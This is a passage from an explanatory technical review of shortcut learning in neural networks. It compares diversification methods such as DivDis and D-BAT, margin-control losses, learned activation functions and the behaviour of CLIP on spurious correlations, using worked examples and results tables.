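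Teney and colleagues write that generalising to new distributions requires information beyond the training examples, and that their method can "defer this requirement to an independent model selection stage". The table reports the accuracy of the best model on each test set, which is what the method would achieve if this later stage always picked the best model.

The gains on ordinary photographs were smaller. In one dataset, six activities, such as climbing, appear in different places in the training and test photographs. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Teney and colleagues point out that the same photographs and labels could equally be used to train a model to recognise places. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best model's average score rose from 82.9% to 84.2%.

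How well the gradient penalty works also depends on the size of the input. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) doubled the width and height of the collages, and their own implementation of the method then found only the digit.

### Making models disagree on unlabelled data

Lee and colleagues propose a different method, DivDis, which adds unlabelled examples from the setting where the model will be used. These can include combinations that never occur in training, such as waterbirds on land. A model that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background label every training image the same way but label these combinations differently.

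DivDis trains one network with several heads, which are final layers that each give their own answer. It minimises

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i D(f_i)

Here L is a head's error on the labelled training data. The other two terms use only the unlabelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. D measures how far a head's overall mix of labels departs from the expected mix, which discourages a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label. Lee and colleagues aim for independent answers instead of opposite ones because a head could reverse all of another head's answers while using the same feature.

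A second method, D-BAT, does reward opposite answers. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first model in the standard way, then a second that minimises

L(h₂) + α · average of −log( p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0) )

The average is over the unlabelled examples, and p₁(0) is the probability the first model gives label 0. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, the sum in brackets would be the chance that the two answers differed. Suppose the first model gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. If the second model also gives label 1 a probability of 0.9, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 0.1 instead, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

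Both methods can work under complete correlation, where remedies that give more weight to counterexamples have none to use. Lee and colleagues removed every counterexample from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for standard training, 26.5% for JTT and 47.1% for Group DRO, but 82.4% for DivDis with two heads. An ordinary pair of models scored 34.8%, or 36.0% when Lee and colleagues chose between them as they had chosen between the two heads. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the heads to differ. The comparison with JTT and Group DRO is uneven, though, because DivDis also received unlabelled images without the correlation and 16 labels for choosing a head.

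Pagliardini and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour and shape each identified the digit perfectly in training. When they assigned colours at random in testing, standard training reached 12.3% accuracy and D-BAT reached 90.2%. On the two-part collages, D-BAT raised accuracy on the photographs from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled collages showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks. The best evidence from real data comes from detecting tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one.

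These results depend on what the unlabelled data contain. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, with two binary features, the second model will use the feature the first one ignored, but their proof requires unlabelled examples that combine the features in new ways. If every unlabelled waterbird also stood on water, training the models to disagree would not separate the bird from the background.

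Badly chosen unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose the first model classifies birds by the background, and all the unlabelled photographs are darker than the training photographs. A second model could follow the background in bright photographs and reverse its answer in dark ones. It would fit the training data and disagree with the first model on the unlabelled data without ever using the bird.

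D-BAT's derivation also assumes that some function is optimal on both the training data and the test data. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because a model that follows shape has a higher training error than one that follows colour.

### How much should the models disagree?

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that each loss finds the core feature only when the shortcut is correct at a particular rate in the unlabelled data. In their example, the data are points in a square. The true label is 1 in the right half and 0 in the left half, while the shortcut predicts 1 in the bottom half and 0 in the top half. The training data come only from the top left quarter, where both rules give 0, and the bottom right quarter, where both give 1. The rules disagree in the other two quarters.

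Every model is a straight line through the centre that separates the two labels. The first model has learned the shortcut. The second model depends on the method and the unlabelled data.

Suppose the unlabelled points come only from the two quarters where the rules conflict, so the shortcut is always wrong on them. D-BAT trains the second model to contradict the first at every one of these points. The true rule, the reverse of the shortcut and every line tilted between those two all do this, but only the true rule also fits all the training data. DivDis trains the second model to be independent of the first, which here means agreeing with it on half of the unlabelled points. The true rule agrees with the first model on none of them, so DivDis picks a diagonal line that cuts both quarters in half.

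Now suppose the unlabelled points come equally from all four quarters, so the shortcut is right half the time. The true rule agrees with the shortcut in two quarters and disagrees in the other two, so their predictions are independent, as DivDis requires. D-BAT still trains the second model to disagree with the first everywhere, including in the two training quarters, where the first model is right. The only line that disagrees everywhere is the shortcut reversed, which gets every training example wrong. Training favours this line anyway because D-BAT's penalty grows without limit as both models' confidence in the same answer approaches 100%.

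The table gives the second model's accuracy over the whole square.

| How often the shortcut is right in the unlabelled data | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Never | True rule, 100% | Diagonal line, 75% |
| Half the time | Reversed shortcut, 50% | True rule, 100% |

As the rate at which the shortcut is right rises from zero to one half, the line that DivDis learns turns gradually from the diagonal towards the true rule. At a rate of one quarter, the line is about 83% accurate. The proof covers a version of DivDis that trains its models one after the other, as D-BAT does. In experiments, the original version also found the true rule when the shortcut was right half the time, but not when the shortcut was always wrong.

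The same pattern appeared in images. On the two-part collages, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the shortcut's error rate in the unlabelled data moved away from the rate that suited each method best. Adjusting the weight of the disagreement term did not recover the loss. The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA in which gender completely predicted hair colour in training. D-BAT scored 84.6% when the shortcut was always wrong in the unlabelled data and 82.8% when it was wrong half the time, while the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%.

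Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two losses according to an estimate of the shortcut's rate, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable rate. Either remedy requires some knowledge of the shortcut, and a developer with that knowledge needs diversification less. DivDis achieved its Waterbirds result with favourable unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues used the validation images, in which the background is independent of the bird.

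Later work has improved the disagreement losses. Gradient descent cannot directly maximise a count of disagreements, so methods use smooth substitutes. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that optimising either of two common substitutes can fail to maximise the actual number of disagreements, even with unlimited data. They add that D-BAT's loss has not been proven to avoid this failure. Their replacement has, and it found more disagreement than earlier losses in almost 80% of their tests. But they tested it on estimating a model's error and detecting harmful shifts in the data, not on avoiding shortcuts. In the example of the square, D-BAT fails because its models disagree too much, and a loss that maximised disagreement more accurately would not correct that.

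### Diverse models that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues prove that when many models are trained, diversity alone cannot guarantee that at least one is likely to be right. For N test examples with two possible labels, there can be 2N − 1 models that all fit the training data, with any two agreeing on at most half of the test examples, yet none is more than 50% accurate on them.

Four test images are enough to show how. Suppose the first two are waterbirds (W) and the last two are landbirds (L).

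| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | W | W | L | L | |
| 1 | W | W | W | W | 2 |
| 2 | L | L | L | L | 2 |
| 3 | W | L | W | L | 2 |
| 4 | L | W | L | W | 2 |
| 5 | W | L | L | W | 2 |
| 6 | L | W | W | L | 2 |
| 7 | L | L | W | W | 0 |

Any two of the seven models agree on two images or on none. The eight rows of answers, including the truth, form a Hadamard code, which coding theorists use because its codewords are all far apart. Such codes exist whenever the number of test images is a power of two, so 1,024 images allow 2,047 models of this kind. Benoit and colleagues place the truth in the code by taking any codeword, noting where it differs from the truth, and reversing the answers at those positions in every codeword. This leaves the distances between codewords unchanged.

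The theorem shows that such a collection exists. A real network would be unlikely to learn it, but the disagreement term does not exclude it. If diversification finds a useful model, it does so because the learning algorithm favours some ways of disagreeing over others. Benoit and colleagues found evidence of this in DivDis and D-BAT, which learned models consistent with the inductive bias of the networks used.

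### The network and the unlabelled data have to match

If inductive bias decides which alternatives a method finds, the choice of network should matter a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods with several architectures and forms of pretraining, on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects pictured in several styles. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, did not reliably predict which network would work. The network with the third-highest ImageNet accuracy failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

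Training more models did little to raise worst-group accuracy. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model stayed at 57.1% whether the collection contained two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, and it did worse with 64 heads than with a few.

This seems to conflict with the results on the four-part collages, where average accuracy over the four parts rose from 73.7% with 8 gradient-diverse models to 78.5% with 96. One difference is that the collages contain four features to find, while Waterbirds was built around two. DivDis also did better on the collages with four heads than with two. Extra models may help when there are more features to find, but they don't correct a network poorly suited to the core feature.

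A further experiment by Benoit and colleagues shows that changing only the unlabelled data can change which network does best. They split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two sets of five, which served as the labels. They then divided the images in two other ways. A plain fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) learns one of these divisions more readily, and a ResNet the other. They kept only training images on which both divisions matched the label, so each network had its own preferred shortcut.

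They then built two sets of unlabelled images. In each set, one shortcut is always wrong and the other is right half the time. The table gives D-BAT's percentage accuracy on new images from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

| Unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's shortcut is always wrong | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The ResNet's shortcut is always wrong | 55.4 | 77.0 |

The training data were identical in all four cases. The architecture determined which shortcut the first model learned, and D-BAT did well when that shortcut was always wrong in the unlabelled data, as in the example of the square. A developer could therefore conclude from one set of unlabelled images that the MLP is the better network, and from another that the ResNet is.

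More recent attempts have also had trouble moving beyond simple cases. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by David Yunis, reports a method that overcame shortcuts in simple settings without special assumptions about the task, loss or architecture. On larger image networks, though, it did no better than an ensemble of networks with different random starts. A second method, which makes networks differ in which examples they treat as similar, did improve on random ensembles of image networks. In language modelling, no version of the second method or of several others beat random ensembles on out-of-distribution text.

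### Choosing from a short list

Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone always picks the best model in the collection, so their low figures come from collections that lacked a good one. When a collection contains a good model, very little information may be enough to find it.

If two models disagree about an image and there are only two possible labels, the correct label shows which model is wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree and ask a person to label only the top few. On the two-part collages, one label was enough to find the better head, while choosing images at random took up to 32 labels. With complete correlation, DivDis did better with 4 labels than standard training or DFR did with 128.

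Lee and colleagues also give a bound for images chosen at random. To find the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

images, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels give 95% confidence. For 64 heads with the same gap between the top two, the number rises only to 63. But if two heads differ by only 10 points, it is 877. A long list of candidates therefore costs little, provided that the best one is clearly better than the rest.

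These labels have to come from data where the features predict different labels. If the features are completely correlated in the training data, more labelled training images would not help choose between the candidates, since every candidate already classifies them correctly.

A person can also choose between the heads without labelling anything. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most affect a network's answer. On the collages, one head used the digit and the other used the photograph, so a single training image was enough to tell them apart. Someone who knows that the task is to recognise vehicles can then pick the head that uses the photograph. The data still don't determine the right feature, but choosing between two visible alternatives is easier than listing every possible shortcut before training.

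The benefit was smaller on a real medical shortcut, the tubes that drain a collapsed lung. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 on X-rays of patients without a drain and barely changed it on X-rays of patients with one. Even this gain relied on knowing about the shortcut, because Lee and colleagues had balanced the unlabelled X-rays between patients with and without drains. On the ordinary version of CelebA, which contains counterexamples, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT tuned on group labels.

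A developer can keep several candidates instead of choosing one. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) keeps all the heads of an ensemble and gives more weight to those that best fit a small labelled set from the new setting, without retraining the network.

Disagreement between models can also warn that an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles to recognise five kinds of object, then tested them on pictures from a different collection. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, while D-BAT's probabilities were mostly below 0.7. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) similarly treats inconsistent answers as a sign that an unlabelled example belongs to none of the known classes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads to agree on clean satellite and aerial images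 and disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement can flag unfamiliar inputs. For shortcuts, disagreement could be used to refer a picture of a waterbird on land to a person, as long as at least one model had learned to classify by the bird.

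## Can a different inductive bias do the work?

Another approach is to change which features a network prefers, so that it learns the core feature from ordinary labelled data and nobody has to know what the shortcut is. Puli, Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for this in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023). They study tasks where the core feature always matches the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds, and trace the failure of standard training to its loss function, which a developer can replace. The impossibility theorem in *Nuisances via Negativa*, which Puli also co-wrote, doesn't rule this out, because its proof uses a core feature that is right only 90% of the time.

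### Why standard training favours the shortcut

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which for two labels is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the size of the model's score for an example, positive if the score has the right sign and negative if not. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. With enough training, the weights of a linear model that fits its training data therefore approach the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

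Puli and colleagues study inputs of the form

x = (B·z, y, δ)

where y is the label (+1 or −1), z is the shortcut, B is a number that amplifies it, and δ is a long list of random values unrelated to the label. The core feature is the second entry, which is the label itself. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. With B = 10, 298 random values and 1,000 training examples, a linear model trained in the standard way reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut worked and about 30% of those where it did not.

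An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, ten of them counterexamples, and each input contains 10,000 random values. A model that copies the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the ordinary examples the same margin, because B multiplies the shortcut by ten. The ten counterexamples then have a margin of −1, which the model can correct using the random values. Each counterexample's random values form a vector with a squared length of about 10,000, nearly perpendicular to the other examples' vectors. Adding 0.0002 times that vector to the weights, with the sign of the example's label, raises its margin by 2 and hardly affects the other examples.

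| Classifier | Margin on ordinary examples | Margin on counterexamples | Size of the weights (root of the sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut and random values | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.12 |

The random vectors overlap slightly, and correcting for this raises the size in the bottom row to about 0.16. The max-margin classifier can be no larger than this. In this setting, its weight on the core feature equals the square of its total size, because both equal the sum of the multipliers with which the training examples enter the solution. That weight is therefore at most about 0.025. The shortcut then has to supply nearly all of the margin on ordinary examples, which makes its influence roughly 40 times that of the core feature.

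The general theorem requires that at most a tenth of the training examples are counterexamples, that there are enough random values for each of them, and that B is large enough. Under these conditions, the shortcut almost certainly has more influence than the core feature, and accuracy on new counterexamples is at most 50%. The model memorises the counterexamples it has seen, as in the simulation by Bayat and colleagues. But here it can do so even with fewer weights than training examples, when few developers would worry about memorisation.

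Simplicity bias alone does not explain this result, since a straight boundary can separate the classes using either feature. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training but does not explain why they do not learn the better feature later. *Peel, Don't Whack* (November 2026) cites both biases as the reason networks learn shortcuts.

### Losses that penalise large margins

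A model that uses only a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that no other model can do this in their linear example, which has more training examples than weights. Putting any weight on the shortcut raises the margins of ordinary examples and lowers those of counterexamples, and the inputs contain too few random values to even them out.

They therefore propose "margin control", a family of losses that fall as the margin grows to some threshold and rise beyond it. In the table, f is the model's score and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

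| Loss | How it differs from cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| σ-damp | Multiplies the score by 1 − σ(m/T), so the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T |
| σ-stitch | Follows cross-entropy up to a margin of u, then treats a margin of m as if it were 2u − m |
| marg-log | Adds λ · log(1 + f²) |
| Spectral decoupling (SD) | Adds λ · f² |

With λ = 0.1, for example, the SD loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2. A model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on ordinary examples than on counterexamples, so reducing the largest margins also reduces its reliance on the shortcut. Earlier work introduced SD with a different justification.

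Puli and colleagues compared these losses with standard training, JTT and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC). Like JTT, CNC uses a first model to estimate the groups. It then trains a second model to represent examples with the same label similarly, even if they seem to belong to different groups. The researchers chose every method's settings once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels, and once by average accuracy with both classes weighted equally, which does not. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

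| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, none | CivilComments, group labels | CivilComments, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 71.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 | 60.0 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
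| marg-log | 78.2 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| SD | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 67.8 |

The results without group labels are more impressive, as each of the four losses beat all three other methods on every dataset and required no more computation than standard training. With group labels, the comparison on Waterbirds is less convincing because Liu and colleagues had reported 86.7% for JTT, which is higher than any figure in that column. Each entry is also an average of only two runs.

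Margin control may also explain why ordinary tuning sometimes works well. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of standard training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes training too unstable for margins to keep growing. Their best standard model had nearly the same loss on ordinary examples and counterexamples. But choosing that model's settings required group labels. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 57.5%.

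### What margin control assumes

Margin control requires no knowledge of the shortcut, but it assumes that the core feature determines the label. A developer with hand-labelled photographs of birds can be fairly sure of this without considering the backgrounds.

Colored MNIST violates the assumption. A model that follows shape has negative margins on the images with flipped labels, so a preference for equal margins no longer selects it. A different loss could not solve the problem in general, because a loss that favoured shape here would also favour it on MCOLOR, where colour is the core feature. Puli and colleagues mention a weaker condition, that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the core feature is known. This condition would cover comments whose toxicity is ambiguous, but they leave open whether equal margins are the right goal in that case.

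The losses also need training examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label. If the two always agreed, copying the shortcut would give equal margins too, and in the linear example would need only a tenth of the weight. A second requirement is that the feature that always matches the label is the core feature. If that feature is instead a clerk's stamp on the X-rays, margin control favours the stamp.

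The uniqueness theorem does not cover models with more weights than training examples, which include most neural networks. Many such models can give all examples the same margin, so selecting one requires another criterion, such as a penalty on large weights. The evidence that margin control helps networks is therefore experimental.

### A preference that survives margin control

Lim and colleagues argue that large margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning. They use the neural tangent kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how strongly a small training step on input x′ changes a network's output for input x. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so one can calculate how the outputs will change.

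The kernel splits any set of target outputs into patterns called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the initial error in a pattern remains after time t. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, 63% of the error in the second pattern remains when the error in the first has fallen to 1%. Lim and colleagues define a feature as an eigenfunction, which extends such a pattern from the training examples to all possible inputs.

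Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks whose inputs form round clusters. Most examples belong to large clusters where the shortcut matches the label, and the counterexamples form small ones. They show that directions towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin. The network learns directions with larger eigenvalues first, so it learns the shortcut first.

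This explains the order of learning, but the more important result concerns the network after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

π_k · r / (v + π_k · r²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, r is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that r is 1 and that two clusters hold 47.5% and 2.5% of the data. If v is 0.1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.20. If v is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.96, so the imbalance nearly disappears. Under squared error, then, the advantage of the large clusters comes from variation within clusters.

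A corollary connects this to margin control. As the SD penalty grows without limit, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would give. This happens because a strong penalty keeps the scores close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost linear in the margin, with slope −1/2. A linear loss plus a penalty on the squared score is the same, up to a constant, as squared error with a very small target. So where squared error leads to a shortcut, increasingly strict margin control leads to the same shortcut.

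The two papers are consistent because they assume different things about the core feature. In the linear example, the core feature equals the label exactly, and squared error with unlimited data gives the shortcut no weight. In the clusters, every direction is noisy, so no linear model can give all examples the same margin. If we add normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 to the core feature in the linear example, the feature's sign matches the label 84% of the time, and squared error gives the shortcut about 2.2 times as much influence as the core feature. The shortcut now carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, which margin control assumes does not happen.

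Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, using cross-entropy, squared error and SD. They defined each group's "shortcut label" as the class the trained network assigned to most of its images. On Waterbirds, this is "waterbird" for waterbirds on water and "landbird" for everything else. On 500 training images, the shortcut label aligned better than the true label with the kernel's top eigenvectors. The network's test predictions also matched the shortcut label slightly more often than the true label (about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds, and 95.3% against 95.1% on CelebA). The pattern was the same for all three losses.

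This is weak evidence against margin control. The researchers chose the shortcut labels to fit the network's answers, so a better match was almost guaranteed. The network classified 47.2% of waterbirds on land correctly, and if that figure had been above 50%, the shortcut label would have been identical to the true one. The difference in alignment on Waterbirds was also small, at 0.015 with a reported spread of 0.045 over five runs. Lim and colleagues used a single strength for SD, while Puli and colleagues tuned it. The theorem is the stronger part of the reply, since real core features are rarely free of noise.

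### Learning the bias from data

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the network's activation function instead of the loss. Each unit applies this function to the weighted sum of its inputs. The usual choice is ReLU or a smooth variant, and earlier work had found that ReLU is a major source of simplicity bias.

Teney and colleagues search for a better activation function in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the activation function held fixed. The outer loop adjusts the function to lower the network's error on held-out examples. The function consists of about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines, so it can take almost any shape. The researchers measure a trained network's complexity by moving in a straight line from one training example to another and adding up how much the output rises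 and falls along the way.

The search brought almost no improvement on four standard image classification datasets. When it started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant that is already popular. The gains were larger when the same images became a regression task, in which the network outputs a single number that is rounded to the nearest class number. They were larger still on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

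| Task | ReLU | Learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Regression, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Regression, house numbers (SVHN) | 42.9 | 54.1 |
| Regression, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| Average of 22 algorithmic tasks, one function for all | 19.9 | 61.5 |

On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Most of these improvements came with more complex trained networks, but the best level of complexity varied between datasets. A function suited to one task could also worsen performance on another. The one learned for regression on house numbers lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 61.0%.

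Teney and colleagues also tried the method on collages of a digit and a photograph, this time with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. They then learned two activation functions from the same ambiguous training images. The held-out collages had random photographs for one function and random digits for the other. Each function biased new networks towards the part that had not been randomized, though a network trained for long enough still came to rely mainly on the digit.

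This shows that a shortcut preference depends partly on design. But the information about which half of the collage to rely on came from the held-out collages, in which someone had already broken the correlation. The activation function stores that information in a reusable form, and the same function would be wrong for a task where the digit is the core feature.

### Biases that help with one change and hurt with another

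The best bias depends on what will change after training, even for a single set of training images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* adjusted the bias of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, by making its activation functions smoother. Smoother functions make the network less sensitive to fine detail, which the paper treats as a stronger simplicity bias. A ResNet-50 version, further trained on CIFAR-10, gave these accuracies in per cent:

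| Test | Original activation function | Smoother function |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newly collected versions, average | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Images altered by an adversarial attack (PGD) | 41.2 | 26.6 |

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image to mislead the network. A developer should prefer the smoother function if they expect new photographs of the same objects, but not if they expect an attacker. The choice also depends on the type of attack, since weakening the bias of a vision transformer helped against four attacks that use the network's gradients, but not against one that rearranges pixels.

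*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared a small transformer with an MLP. Each feature in the data is a string of bits, and the label it indicates depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A feature is less available when its string is longer, and less predictive when it indicates the wrong label in some examples. The transformer handled unreliable features better, while the MLP was better at learning complex ones.

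In the test most relevant to shortcuts, five easy features were each right 60% of the time, and one harder feature was always right. A majority vote of the easy features would be right about 68% of the time, so a network had to learn the harder feature to do well. With 8,000 training examples, both the MLP and the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly but mostly failed to learn the harder feature once it had ten or more bits. When Paren supplied new examples at every step, which made memorising impossible, the MLP improved and the transformer often got worse.

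The amount of data could also change which network did better. In another dataset, which had five features, the harder a feature was to extract, the more reliable it was. A small transformer reached about 78% with 8,000 examples, far above the best MLP, but the MLPs did better with large samples.

Some of the transformer's apparent preference came from slow learning. On a single 18-bit feature with 80,000 examples, its accuracy was still at chance after 10,000 steps but reached 100% after 100,000. The transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and Paren trained it with different settings, so the differences between the two models do not come from architecture alone.

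### When the simple feature is the right one

If colour and shape both match the label on every training image, a bias towards simple features favours colour. Strengthening that bias helps with sorting tomatoes by ripeness but hurts with reading digits. Strengthening a bias towards complex features has the opposite effect, because it favours shape.

Some recent papers state what kind of task their methods assume. *Fairness is Not Flat* (2026) assumes that shortcuts are simple enough for a linear model to find, while the true causes of human behaviour are more complex. It trains a linear model directly on the inputs and treats disproportionately large weights as signs of a shortcut. In a table of tomato measurements, this would flag colour as a possible shortcut. *ProME* (2026) uses low margins to find counterexamples, and proves that this works if standard training has learned the shortcut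 and the remaining noise is small. If standard training had learned the core feature instead, low margins would tend to mark mislabelled or unusual examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* calls such assumptions about which features networks learn faster or represent more simply "tenuous".

A developer could try several biases and compare them on held-out data, but as with choosing among diverse models, the data must come from conditions where the features predict different labels. Without such data, the developer has to choose a bias based on knowledge of the task. Even knowing only that people assigned the labels by looking at the object is a good reason to try margin control, although it doesn't help if the training set contains no counterexamples.

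## Do pretraining, scale and written instructions change the answer?

Pretraining can supply knowledge about a task that its training set lacks. A vision-language model such as CLIP trains on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, and learns to represent each image and its caption by similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, a developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model picks the description that best matches the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the task.

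There are two reasons to expect such a model to avoid shortcuts. A web-scale collection includes many pictures in which a given shortcut fails, such as pictures of blond men or of ducks on lawns. The description also specifies which feature the model should use, for example whether the task in Waterbirds is to name the bird or the habitat.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 open models on zero-shot classification. On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the best model had a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%. This was slightly higher than the 88.9% that Liu and colleagues had reported for Group DRO, using a much smaller network and a group label for every training image.

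This success does not contradict the theorem of Lin and colleagues, which concerns what a learner can infer from input-label pairs alone, because captions and instructions add information. In the digit example, an instruction to name the digit rules out the process in which colour is the core feature, if the model has learned from other data that "digit" refers to a shape. The developer now has to assume that the pretraining data separated the two features and that the model connects the instruction to the right feature.

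### A shortcut in billions of images

The first assumption fails when data from the web contain the same correlation. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many "carton" images in the ImageNet training set have a Chinese watermark across the middle. They added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image and retested a range of models. The table gives accuracies in per cent and changes in percentage points.

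| Model | Pretraining data | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 86.9 | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million captioned images | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 2 billion captioned images | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 |

The last column is the better evidence of a shortcut. A watermark hides part of the object, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, but it should not make cartons easier to recognise. CLIP also relied on the watermark, though less than the models trained only on ImageNet did. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the web collection used to train some CLIP models, which probably explains CLIP's reliance on the watermark.

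### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two shortcuts are independent for a given type of car, so both fail in only 0.25% of images. Li and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

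*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen in a linear model whose features err independently. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives each feature a vote equal to its log-odds of being right, which is 2.9 for a feature that is right 95% of the time and 2.2 for one that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the feature for the car itself is right 90% of the time. The table shows the total vote for the correct label in images where that feature is right.

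| Which shortcuts match the car | Total vote with both shortcuts | Total vote after removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Object only | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Background only | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Neither | −3.7 | −0.7 |

A negative total means a wrong answer. Removing the background shortcut turns the third row from right to wrong, because the background had been cancelling out the misleading object. The lowest total still rises, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts. The developer can stop once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

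The effects of shortcuts don't always add up like this. In *MiMu* (2025), the performance of models trained with both a background shortcut and a weaker one fell between that of models trained with each shortcut alone.

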